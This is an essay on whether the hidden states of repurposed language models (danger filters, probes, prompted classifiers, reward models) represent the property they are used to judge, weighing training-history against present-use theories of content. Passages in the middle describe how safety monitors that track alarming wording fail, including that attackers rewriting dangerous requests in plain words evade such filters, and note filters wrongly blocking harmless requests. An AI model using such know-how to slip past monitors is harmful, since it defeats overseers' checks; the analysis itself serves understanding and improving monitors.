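# Whether repurposed language models' internal states match the task they are used for

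## How a language model is repurposed, and what a match would be

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Most people use one as a chatbot, after its developers have trained it further to give answers that human raters like. Engineers and researchers also use these models for other work, such as sorting requests into dangerous and harmless ones, monitoring other AI systems, or marking exam answers. A repurposed model is one used for a task other than the one its training rewarded.

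Repurposed models often do such work well, but it can be unclear what their internal states represent. A model that sorts requests by danger may have an internal state that represents danger, or one that represents something that usually accompanies danger, such as alarming vocabulary. Either state would produce the same sorting most of the time. Philosophers of mind have long argued over what makes an internal state, in an animal or a machine, about one thing rather than another. The question matters to engineers because a filter that responds to vocabulary will fail on some requests that a filter that responds to danger would handle correctly.

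### Training and hidden states

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model learns to compute the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained model should put most of the probability on "be" as the next word. During training, a loss function measures how far the model falls short of this, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to reduce the loss. Developers repeat this step over text that often runs to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers make it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which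 means training it further, first on example conversations and then on answers that people have ranked.

Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities lies a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. At each layer, and for each token position, the network computes a list of numbers, the hidden state. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

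h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attn(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l for token t. The attention term, Attn, adds information from the text up to that token, and the MLP term comes from a small network inside the layer. Each layer adds these two terms to the hidden state from the layer below. In the four base models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the hidden state is a list of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

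Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers should stand for. Training feedback applies to the model's output, and the hidden states become whatever helps produce a good output. Their meaning is therefore open to dispute, and for each way of reusing a model, it matters whether feedback on the new task affects them.

### Four ways to reuse a model

The simplest way to repurpose a language model is to write an instruction, append the text that needs judging, and read the model's reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this with Google's Gemini models, using a fixed prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and a program to turn each reply into a verdict. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so feedback on the new task can only lead people to revise the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts,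 found no significant improvement, and kept the one they had.

A written reply leaves out much of what the model has computed. Before a model answers "4" on a five-point scale, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "3" and "2", and a user with access to those probabilities can read them. Suppose a grader, a model that scores or ranks answers, puts 0.40 on "4", 0.35 on "3" and 0.25 on "2". The most likely score is 4, but the mean is 3.15. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these two ways of scoring and found that the mean did better in every setting they tried.

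McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a related method to identify conversations that might lead to serious harm. Because models often refused to discuss such material, they supplied two continuations, one judging the conversation high-stakes and one judging it low-stakes, and measured the log-likelihoods the model assigned to them, a and b respectively. The score for "high-stakes" is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). This method also leaves the weights unchanged. Using labelled examples to choose a cut-off for the score adjusts one number outside the model.

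A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states rather than its output. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as dangerous if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples of dangerous and harmless requests sets the probe's weights but leaves the model unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the model and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the second step uses only the hidden states of the already trained model. Labels may also guide the choice of layer. McKenzie and colleagues tested different layers of Llama-3.3-70B on labelled data before settling on layer 31.

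Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute, since they use hidden states that the model already computes when it answers a user. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about six orders of magnitude less compute than running a second model as a monitor (a system that flags inputs, outputs or actions of a given kind). Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They also combined methods, using a probe for the clear cases and a prompted model for the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

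Only retraining uses errors on the new task to change the model's own weights. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, with a linear classification layer, then trained the whole network on labelled conversations. This training could change any weight in the network, and therefore the hidden states. Developers make reward models in much the same way. A reward model outputs a single number for an answer, and training adjusts its weights so that, of two answers, the one people preferred gets the higher number.

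Retraining a model for a task doesn't guarantee that its internal states match the task, because the training rewards agreement with the labels. If nearly every dangerous example in the training set contains alarming words, a network can agree with the labels by detecting those words. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their training conversations, and the first attempts relied too much on particular words to convey high or low stakes. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent varied situations before writing requests to fit them. They also used a classifier based only on word counts to find and discard examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the stakes.

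Prompting, score-reading and probing all use the hidden states that the model's earlier training produced. Those states acquired whatever meaning they have while the model was being trained to predict text or to produce responses that raters prefer, unless, as some philosophers hold, the new use can itself change what the states represent.

### Content, and three claims about a state

The content of a hidden state is what the state represents, whether correctly or not. A repurposed model's states match its task when the content of the states that produce its verdict is the property the model is used to judge. That property is danger for a danger filter, quality for an essay grader, and correctness for a proof checker.

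The important part of that definition is that a representation can be right or wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) begins from a long tradition that explains representation through information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. But smoke without a fire doesn't misrepresent anything. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog makes no error when it snaps at a bee. The state misrepresents the bee as a fly only if it is *supposed* to respond to flies.

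The same choice comes up with danger filters. XSTest, a set of prompts for testing whether models are over-cautious, pairs harmless requests with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. One pair is "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a piece of software, and "How can I kill a person?" A filter might wrongly block the first question because one of its hidden states rises at the word "kill". Whether the state is also wrong depends on what it represents. If it represents danger, it misrepresents the request, meaning that it is wrong about the thing it represents. But if it represents alarming wording, it is correct, since the request does contain an alarming word, and the fault lies with whoever relied on it to find danger. The two cases are easy to confuse because from outside both look like one wrongly blocked request.

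To keep the two apart it helps to separate three claims that discussions of language models often run together: that a state carries information about a property, that the system uses this information for its verdict, and that the state has the function of carrying it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives exact versions of the claims about information and use. Write Z for the property and h for the hidden state. The information that h carries about Z is

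I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Over a given set of inputs, a state carries information about danger if looking at it makes one less unsure which requests are dangerous. Harding's test for this is a probe that succeeds on examples outside its training set.

A hidden state can carry information that nothing in the model uses. Researchers test whether a system uses the information through interventions, which are deliberate changes to the state. Harding proposes removing the information about Z, leaving the rest of the state as it was, and checking whether the output gets worse. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. If a model that used to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" makes agreement errors once a researcher has erased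 singular and plural from its hidden states, it was relying on that information. When a probe is added, the system could be either the language model or the whole monitor, which includes the probe. The monitor uses the state, because the probe computes the verdict from it, but the language model may not use the same information in anything it writes.

The claim about function concerns what the state is *for*, and it is what allows the state to be wrong. A state may carry and transmit information about danger without having that as its function, just as the frog's state carries some information about bees. A component whose function is to carry information about danger may also fail to carry any, as a broken thermometer does, and it then misrepresents. Philosophers disagree about where functions come from. Many hold that they come from the training that selected a state for what it did, while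 Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, holds that they come from how people use the system now. Harding does not take sides. She requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, and she stipulates the task, noting that nobody need have optimised the model for it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, omits even the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, and objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general.

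### A thousand requests

An invented example shows how much these claims can differ even when two filters are equally accurate. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and 500 are harmless. The dangerous ones usually have alarming wording and the harmless ones usually don't, but there are exceptions. One filter relies on a state that tracks only wording, which is on for every alarmingly worded request and off for every plainly worded one. The other relies on a state that tracks danger but is wrong for one in ten requests of every kind, whether dangerous or harmless, alarmingly or plainly worded.

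| Kind of request | Number | Correct verdicts, wording state | Correct verdicts, noisy danger state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarmingly worded | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Dangerous, plainly worded | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Harmless, alarmingly worded | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Harmless, plainly worded | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both filters are 90% accurate, and each misses 50 dangerous requests and raises 50 false alarms, so an engineer who sees only those totals cannot tell them apart. If the mix changes so that each of the four kinds has 250 requests, the noisy danger state stays at 90%, but the wording state falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. It is right only about the dangerous requests that sound alarming and the harmless ones that sound plain, 500 in all.

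Harding's formula gives the same result in bits. In the original mix, where half the requests are dangerous, the uncertainty about danger is one bit. Knowing the wording reduces it to about 0.47, so the wording state carries about 0.53 bits of information about danger. In the balanced mix it carries none. The state is the same in both calculations, so whether it carries information about danger depends on how strongly danger correlates with the wording in the data. A successful probe therefore shows that the state carries this information only for the kind of data on which the probe was tested.

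High accuracy therefore does not establish what the states represent, and published claims sometimes go beyond what accuracy can show. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B with F1 scores (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 83% to 99% on three sets of harmful and harmless text, and concludes that safety-relevant information is already present in the states. The conclusion is fair as a claim about information on those three sets. The scores alone do not show that the states represent safety, because states that tracked only wording could also produce high scores if the harmful and harmless texts were worded differently.

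The balanced set shows what the state tracks, but not what its function is. Someone who thinks its function is to carry information about danger can accept the 50% figure and say that the state misrepresents danger half the time, while someone who thinks its function is to register wording will say that it has never been wrong. They agree about every verdict but disagree about what would count as a repair. Deciding between them requires an argument about where functions come from.

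Real hidden states are seldom as pure as the two in the table. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts both contain alarming words. The probes beat classifiers that saw only the text, so they had picked up more than vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the same probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful. A probe reading a pure danger state would have flagged none of those harmless requests, and one reading a pure wording state would have flagged most of them. Some probes trained by Wang, Wei and colleagues generalised much worse: they were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but recognised almost none of the malicious requests in other collections.

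Such results are why the difference matters even to people with no interest in the philosophy of mind. Suppose two engineers know only that their filter is 90% accurate. One believes that its internal state tracks danger with some noise, so she expects the accuracy to hold when people phrase their requests differently, but worries about kinds of danger that were missing from the test. The other believes that the state tracks wording, so he expects errors wherever alarming words don't signal danger, as on a forum for crime novelists, and wherever attackers have learned to ask politely. If attackers rewrote 1,000 dangerous requests in plain words, a filter whose state tracks danger with that much noise would still catch 900 of them, while one whose state tracks wording would catch none.

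## Arguments that training history fixes what a state represents

Many philosophers would decide whether a filter's hidden state represents danger or alarming words by asking how the state came to exist. On their view, a state's function is what it did in the past that caused some process to produce or keep it, and the state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. This kind of function is called a selected or etiological function, and theories that derive content from it are called teleosemantics. Ruth Millikan developed one of the best-known versions in the 1980s. Nicholas Shea's 2018 version also covers learning from feedback, which makes it easier to apply to neural networks.

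### The frog and the fly

Selected functions are meant to explain why a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at something other than a fly, such as a pellet. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) sets out Shea's explanation. Over many generations, frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because most of these were flies, which are nutritious. Catching pellets never helped a frog survive, so a frog that catches one has failed at what the habit is for, which is getting food. Iwan Williams has since come to think that functions depend on present use.

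Generalising from such cases, Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of the same kind helped create or strengthen the disposition that now produces it. This can happen through natural selection. It can also happen within an animal's lifetime, because a habit of finding food helps the animal survive and so keep the habit, and an animal that learns from feedback repeats whatever brought it food.

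Philosophers in this tradition disagree about what the frog's perceptual states represent. Karen Neander, whose account Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, agrees that toads with the relevant perceptual states did better because they caught more flies. But she holds that the states represent small, dark, moving things, because their function is to respond to such things. On her view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly, even though it gets no food.

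Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but they do learn from feedback. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist through further adjustment, and their function is the part they play in reducing it. They concede that mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm moves the weights toward lower error, but they think this doesn't matter because both processes set a goal and so separate normal from abnormal pursuit of it. Shea's account supports them, since it counts learning from feedback as a source of function whether or not it resembles evolution.

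### Probable text and apt answers

If training gives states their functions, then what those states represent depends on what the training rewarded. For a base model, that is predicting the next token. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this task lies wholly within language, because it concerns only the probabilities of words given other words. He has since modified his position, but Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the original argument with a thought experiment. If a model were trained on text in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing, it would plausibly learn to predict that text very well. Grindrod concludes that prediction training does not plausibly give a model any function that involves the world.

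Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) make the most developed case on the other side in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. On their account, a state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to what it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Text supplies the causal relation indirectly, since events in the world, such as fires and elections, cause people to write about them. In the 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Williams sees a significant hurdle for this approach, because people often use words when the things they name are absent, as when they discuss the past or tell stories.

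The main argument about the history of selection appeals to fine-tuning. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in a blog post about the paper that a state that helps a model give true answers persists through this training because of the information it carries. A camera would make no difference by itself, because states that process images also need the right history before they represent more than patterns of pixels.

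Williams reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the feedback in prediction training and preference training. Prediction training does not penalise the most likely continuation of a text for being false. In preference training, which relies on people's rankings of answers, raters can mark an answer down because it is false or incoherent. Prediction training also favours many apt answers because they are probable text, but only preference training favours them for being apt.

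His example is a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it for a while, so people go on writing that Warsaw is the capital, and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word, so it is still correct if the model's task is to predict text. But it is now wrong if the task is to name the capital, although nothing inside the model has changed.

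Some invented figures show how little further prediction training would do to correct the error. Suppose that after the move 98% of new sentences beginning "The capital of Poland is" continue with "Warsaw" and 2% with "Kraków". The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "Warsaw" 0.98 and "Kraków" 0.02 has an average loss of

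−(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10

A model that reverses these probabilities, and so favours the true capital, does far worse:

−(0.98 ln 0.02 + 0.02 ln 0.98) ≈ 3.83

Training on this text would push the better-informed model back towards "Warsaw". A rater who knew about the move would push it the other way.

The example concerns the whole model's task, but a hidden state inside it may have a different function. Williams allows that a base model could represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For instance, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust away from it. Or it might rely only on which city names usually appear with which country names. For Australia, the true capital and the city most often mentioned with the country would differ if, as Williams thinks likely, writers mention Australia more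 often with Sydney than with Canberra. He proposes intervening on the hidden states to test which of the two the model represents.

### What prediction alone can select for

Board games are the clearest case in which prediction training could favour states that track something other than text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of the board. The model usually produced legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise. The legal moves depend on where the black and white discs lie, so a state that tracks the board makes the next move easier to predict. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7%, and altering those states changed the moves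 that the model produced.

From cases like this, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively than they do about fine-tuning, that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Training rewards accurate prediction, which depends on information about the board, and it keeps the board states because they carry that information. Grindrod's artificial language does not rule this out, because it shows only that a model can learn to predict text that describes no world. A model trained on text that does describe one may still learn about it.

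How far the argument extends beyond games depends on how closely text follows the facts. A legal move in Othello always fits the board, so information about the board always helps prediction. But writers make mistakes, lie and invent stories, so a state that tracks true capitals helps only as far as writers get capitals right. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, allowing some moves and forbidding others, so the game may reveal little about whether models represent physical processes. Later research suggested that some of Othello-GPT's success came from a collection of heuristics alongside its model of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein find broader support in work by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks only on sequences output by hidden processes. The networks came to carry information about the current condition of each process.

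The argument also gives a base model some chance of having a state that represents danger. People write objections and warnings in reply to dangerous requests but not harmless ones, so a state that tracked danger would help the model predict their replies. A state that tracked what people find alarming would help at least as much, and when the two differ, the replies reflect what people find alarming. Prediction training may therefore favour a state that tracks human reactions over one that tracks danger itself.

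### Facts, beliefs and raters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to defend a sceptical view, on which a base model's states represent co-occurrence statistics and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and annotations. Raters, too, can reward only what they believe to be true. The paper adds that a system may be competent in worldly matters, at least where understanding is concerned, without representing the world.

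Williams's example can be extended to separate text, belief and fact. Suppose raters eventually learn of the move to Kraków, but most text still names Warsaw. A state that formed before the move and leads to the answer "Warsaw" would then fare as follows.

| What the state represents | Before the move | After the move, news not yet out | Raters know, most text out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest next word | Correct | Correct | Correct |
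| What raters believe the capital to be | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| The actual capital | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Until raters hear the news, they reward "Warsaw" although it is false. Their belief determines the reward, and the fact affects it only through that belief, which favours the sceptical reading. Williams could reply that raters' beliefs about capitals are mostly true because people check them, so the facts help to explain which answers earned a reward. The frog example supports this reply only partly. The frog's eye responds to shapes, but a pellet does not nourish the frog, whatever the frog takes it to be, whereas a false answer can earn a full reward from a mistaken rater. The difficulty is smaller when the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, as when a program runs a model's code and checks whether it works.

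Cojocariu (2023) makes a more general objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023). Frogs that missed flies went hungry, so the world their states are about also selected those states, whereas a language model's training selects for acceptable language. Raters use their knowledge of the world when they judge that language, but on Cojocariu's view the model's link to the world is then only borrowed from the raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and ratings, who can easily distort those truths.

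Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers' use of words soon changes, since "outside" now means a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on Martian text. He infers that its states track text about a world rather than the world itself. The delay alone cannot establish this. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, people who hadn't heard would still name Warsaw as the capital, but their thoughts would still be about Poland.

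Cojocariu therefore relies on another difference between the frog and the model. The frog's state responds to the fly from moment to moment, whereas the model has never encountered a fire. Anyone who accepts the uranium example will doubt that every representation needs contact with what it represents. Cojocariu answers that people already have direct experience when they learn words, as a child encounters cats before learning what to call them. This answer requires experience as well as selection, and defenders of selected functions need not accept the added requirement.

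These objections matter more for some repurposed models than for others. Whether a proof is valid depends on its text, and so does most of what makes an essay good. A grader receives that text as input. Whether a request is dangerous depends on facts outside the text, such as chemistry or what the person intends. If language models could represent only text, a proof checker's internal states might still match its task, but a danger filter's could not.

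### What history a match needs

Together, these arguments imply two requirements for a model's internal state to match its new task, though none of them was specifically about filters or graders. The feedback in training must depend on the property that the new task is about, and the state that produces the model's verdict must have formed or survived because it carried information about that property.

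On the selected-function view, what a state represents depends on what explains the training labels, not just on what correlates with them. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same requests with the same labels. One company had experts label each request by the harm it could do. The other used a script that searches for alarming words, and by chance every dangerous request contained one and no harmless request did. The trained networks could have identical weights. But danger explains the first company's labels and wording explains the second's, so on this view the same state would represent danger in one network and wording in the other. Inspecting the networks could not reveal the difference, so one would have to find out how each company produced its labels.

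Grindrod questions whether fine-tuning can meet the second requirement. Language models owe most of their abilities to prediction training, and he finds it odd that a comparatively marginal procedure should determine whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do. Even a brief procedure can also affect why a state persists, which is what the view concerns.

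The doubt is more serious when fine-tuning leaves a state unchanged. Fine-tuning selected that state only if it would have changed the state had the state carried less useful information. This is hard to establish, because fine-tuning changes a state little if the state already serves the new task well, and so causes few errors, or if it plays no part in the task. Experiments are needed to find out how much fine-tuning actually changes hidden states.

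Meeting both requirements still doesn't make a filter reliable. If people labelled by danger the set of requests in which danger and alarming wording agree nine times out of ten, a network trained on those labels might develop a state that responds only to alarming words. Training would have kept the state because alarming words usually meant danger. If Shea's reading of the frog is right, the state represents danger and is wrong about every dangerous request in plain words. On Neander's reading, it represents alarming wording and has made no mistake. A state can therefore match the task in Shea's sense even if the filter misses every dangerous request in plain words. An engineer who knows that a state represents danger in this sense knows what counts as an error, but not how many errors to expect.

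### Prompted models, classifiers and reward models

A prompted base model has had no feedback on its new task, so its states can match the task only if prediction training had already favoured states about the same property, as it may have favoured board states in Othello-GPT. Grindrod describes another possibility, suggested by Coelho Mollo and Millière, that worked examples in a prompt may set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word. Ten requests with danger labels, for example, might give the model's states a temporary function. But the model gets no feedback on its label for the eleventh request, and its weights don't change. The suggestion therefore works only if processing the examples is itself a kind of learning, in which some states prevail over others because they fit the labels. An instruction without examples provides no labels for the states to fit.

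The training history of a prompted chat model suits some tasks better than others. Raters who wanted harmless answers preferred refusals when a request was dangerous, so their feedback depended on danger, or at least on what they considered dangerous. If the states that led to those refusals also produce the verdicts when someone uses the model as a filter, they may match the task, although nobody trained the model to classify requests. A match seems less likely when the model marks physics exams, because raters rewarded it for its own good answers, and a state that helps to write a good answer may play no part in judging someone else's.

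Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states do not match human concepts. Preference training might, for example, produce one state for everything that raters wanted the chatbot to refuse, from bomb-making to insults. Such a state would often be active when a request was dangerous, but its activation by an insult would also be correct, because it would represent what raters wanted refused rather than danger.

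Retraining a classifier on labelled examples comes closest to meeting the requirements for a match, because the labels can depend directly on the new property and errors can change any weight in the network. But if another language model supplies the labels, the feedback depends on that model's outputs, and its mistakes may become part of what the classifier's states have the function of tracking.

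A reward model is trained to predict people's preferences, so using its score to measure correctness repurposes it. Preference and correctness usually agree, but if raters preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training raised the wrong answer's score. This history supports the claim that the model's internal states represent preference. It supports the same claim about correctness only if raters preferred answers because they were correct, for instance because they were working from an answer key.

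### Training the consumer of a state

When engineers train a probe on a frozen model to detect danger, the feedback depends on whether danger is present, but it changes only the probe. If a state's content depends only on why that state formed or survived, training the probe cannot change that content.

Millikan's theory leaves more room for doubt, because it derives content from the needs of the consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail at signs of danger, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so for Millikan the slap means danger, whatever set it off. A probe is likewise a consumer of hidden states. Its training favoured weights that made its outputs agree with the labels, and it works only when the state it reads varies with danger. One might conclude that the state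 now means danger for the monitor, whatever it meant within the language model.

But beavers evolved to slap as well as to take cover. In Millikan's account, producer and consumer have adapted to each other, whereas training a probe adapts only the consumer. The probe is more like a forester who learns to tell a tree's age from its rings. She came to count rings because they carry information about age, but the tree did not grow them for her. Cojocariu cites tree rings as information that nobody regards as content. It seems more defensible to say that training gives content to the probe's own output, the sum that it compares with a threshold. Feedback about danger shaped that sum, which can misrepresent danger, while the hidden state keeps whatever content it had before.

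If so, a monitor's final step can match its task even when no earlier step does. How much this matters depends on how much computation the probe performs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from Othello-GPT's hidden states and compute the board using rules learned in its own training, even if the model did not represent the board. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it needs states that already separate the cases fairly well. It could still combine one state about weapons with another about requests for instructions, producing an indicator of danger that exists only in the probe. If developers then trained the language model so that its probe gave better verdicts, the model as producer and the probe as consumer would have adapted to each other, and the hidden states themselves could acquire the function of tracking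 danger.

### Choosing a model or layer by its score

Developers also select in a more ordinary sense when they test several models or layers and use the one with the best score. This changes no weights, but that alone does not stop it from counting as selection, because natural selection also keeps some existing variants and loses others.

Choosing one model over others arguably counts as part of the history that gives a state its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that carrying the information helped the system persist or reproduce. If a company tests five models as danger filters, deletes four and copies the winner to a thousand servers, the copies exist because the original detected danger well. The states responsible for its score then arguably have the function of tracking danger. The case is weaker if the company chose mainly on price, or would have kept the model anyway as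 a chatbot.

The choice of layer explains why a probe reads a particular state, but not why that state exists or has the form it has. When McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, all 80 layers went on computing their states as before, and they would have done so whichever layer the researchers had chosen. The choice also brings little information from the labels into the system, since picking one of 80 layers conveys at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. Someone who holds that the choice nevertheless gives the state its content would have to say that content depends on what people now use the state for, which is the idea behind Williams's later account of deployment functions.

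## Arguments that present use fixes what a state represents

A company that uses a chat model as a danger filter gives it a job that its training never rewarded. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Iwan Williams argues that this present job, rather than the training, determines what the model's internal states are for and therefore what they represent. He starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts, which people design, deploy and use for their own purposes. Williams thinks these purposes can also settle what the systems' parts are for. By contrast, nobody made frogs for a purpose, so philosophers look to natural selection to find out what a frog's brain states are for.

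### Deployment functions

On this account, a system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. If a component contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, the component's function is to do F. So if a hidden state helps a filter catch dangerous requests by carrying information about danger, its function is to carry that information, and the state represents danger.

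Hidden states seem a poor fit for a theory based on people's purposes. A clockmaker knows what each gear is for, but engineers don't choose what the states in a neural network do and often can't tell. Williams discusses an objection of this kind from Hurshman (2024), who argued that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

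Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. Williams holds that the minerals nevertheless had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. If he is right, a hidden state can have a function that no engineer knows about. Someone who agrees with Hurshman could still answer that the minerals explain why the concrete lasts without being *for* anything. The example makes Williams's view attractive, but it will not persuade a reader who lacks the intuition that the minerals have a function.

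The Romans used the concrete to withstand the sea, but the function of the minerals was to form plates, so a component's function can differ from the system's. Similarly, a filter's function may be to catch dangerous requests, but if a state inside it contributes by registering alarming words, the state's function is to register those words. On this account, using a model to detect danger doesn't guarantee that any of its states represent danger.

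Williams has set out the proposal in a conference abstract. His PhilPeople profile, *Iwan Williams*, lists nine publications but no full paper on it. He is due to speak on the subject in Copenhagen in November 2026, at the *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems* (PhilEvents, 2026). The programme also includes talks by defenders of selected functions and a lecture by Rosa Cao called "Alien meanings and functions without history".

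### Normativity, misrepresentation and explanation

Williams sets three requirements for the functions that give AI states their content. They must be normative, meaning that a component can fall short of what it is supposed to do. They must also allow for misrepresentation and be relevant to the explanations that researchers want. He grants that selected functions meet the first two requirements, and claims that deployment functions meet all three.

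Williams's proposal is normative, unlike Robert Cummins's older idea that a part's function is simply the role it plays in something the whole can do. Under Cummins's idea, a part that stops doing what it did has only changed its role. Williams bases a stricter standard on the system's purpose. A filter is supposed to catch danger because people use it for that, so a component of the filter that no longer makes its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning.

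This works better for whole systems than for components. A component has a deployment function only if it contributes, so one that stops contributing seems to lose its function rather than fail at it. The filter whose state tracked only alarming wording is an example. If the company moved it to the balanced mix of requests, where wording doesn't indicate danger, the state would stop helping to catch danger. On a strict reading of the definition, the state would then lose any function of tracking danger just as errors became more common, so it could no longer misrepresent danger.

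The word "characteristic" suggests a remedy. What a component contributes in normal use could determine its function, and it would then keep that function when conditions change. But someone has to decide which uses are normal. If normal use means how people have used the system so far, the account still depends on history, though on the history of its use rather than its training.

That remedy allows for misrepresentation in a filter whose state tracks danger with some noise. The state normally helps by carrying information about danger, so it misrepresents a request whenever its indication is wrong. Whether the state that tracks wording can misrepresent danger depends on whether we describe its contribution as carrying information about danger or as registering alarming words. Shea and Neander have the same dispute about the frog, and replacing past selection with present use doesn't settle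 it.

Williams prefers deployment functions because he thinks they are more relevant to what researchers want to explain. Researchers who study a model's internals usually want to predict its failures, reduce bad behaviour or make it more useful. They ask how a component helps with the tasks people now set, which may differ from whatever the training stabilised. He is more tentative in Umeå University's *Innehållsbestämning för AI-representationer* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave in Sweden, where he suggests that such explanations should concern success and failure "on our terms".

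The Swampman thought experiment supports the view that present use fixes what a state represents. Swampman is an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the case to ask whether representation requires the right history or can also arise from design and from a state's role within a system. Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

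Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a well-trained danger filter. The accidental filter would make the same mistakes as the trained one, and an engineer would repair both in the same way. On the selected-function view, the accidental filter's states would at first represent nothing. On Williams's view, they could have content as soon as someone used the filter, which is closer to how the engineer would treat it.

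Training history still helps to predict failures. An engineer who learns that the training data was labelled by a script searching for alarming words has good reason to expect the tool to miss harmful requests that are plainly worded. Williams can accept this, because a training record can be evidence of what a state responds to without determining the state's content. The requirement of explanatory relevance therefore favours him when the question is whether a tool works. When the question is why training produced this state rather than another, the history is itself part of the answer.

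### Representation relative to a task

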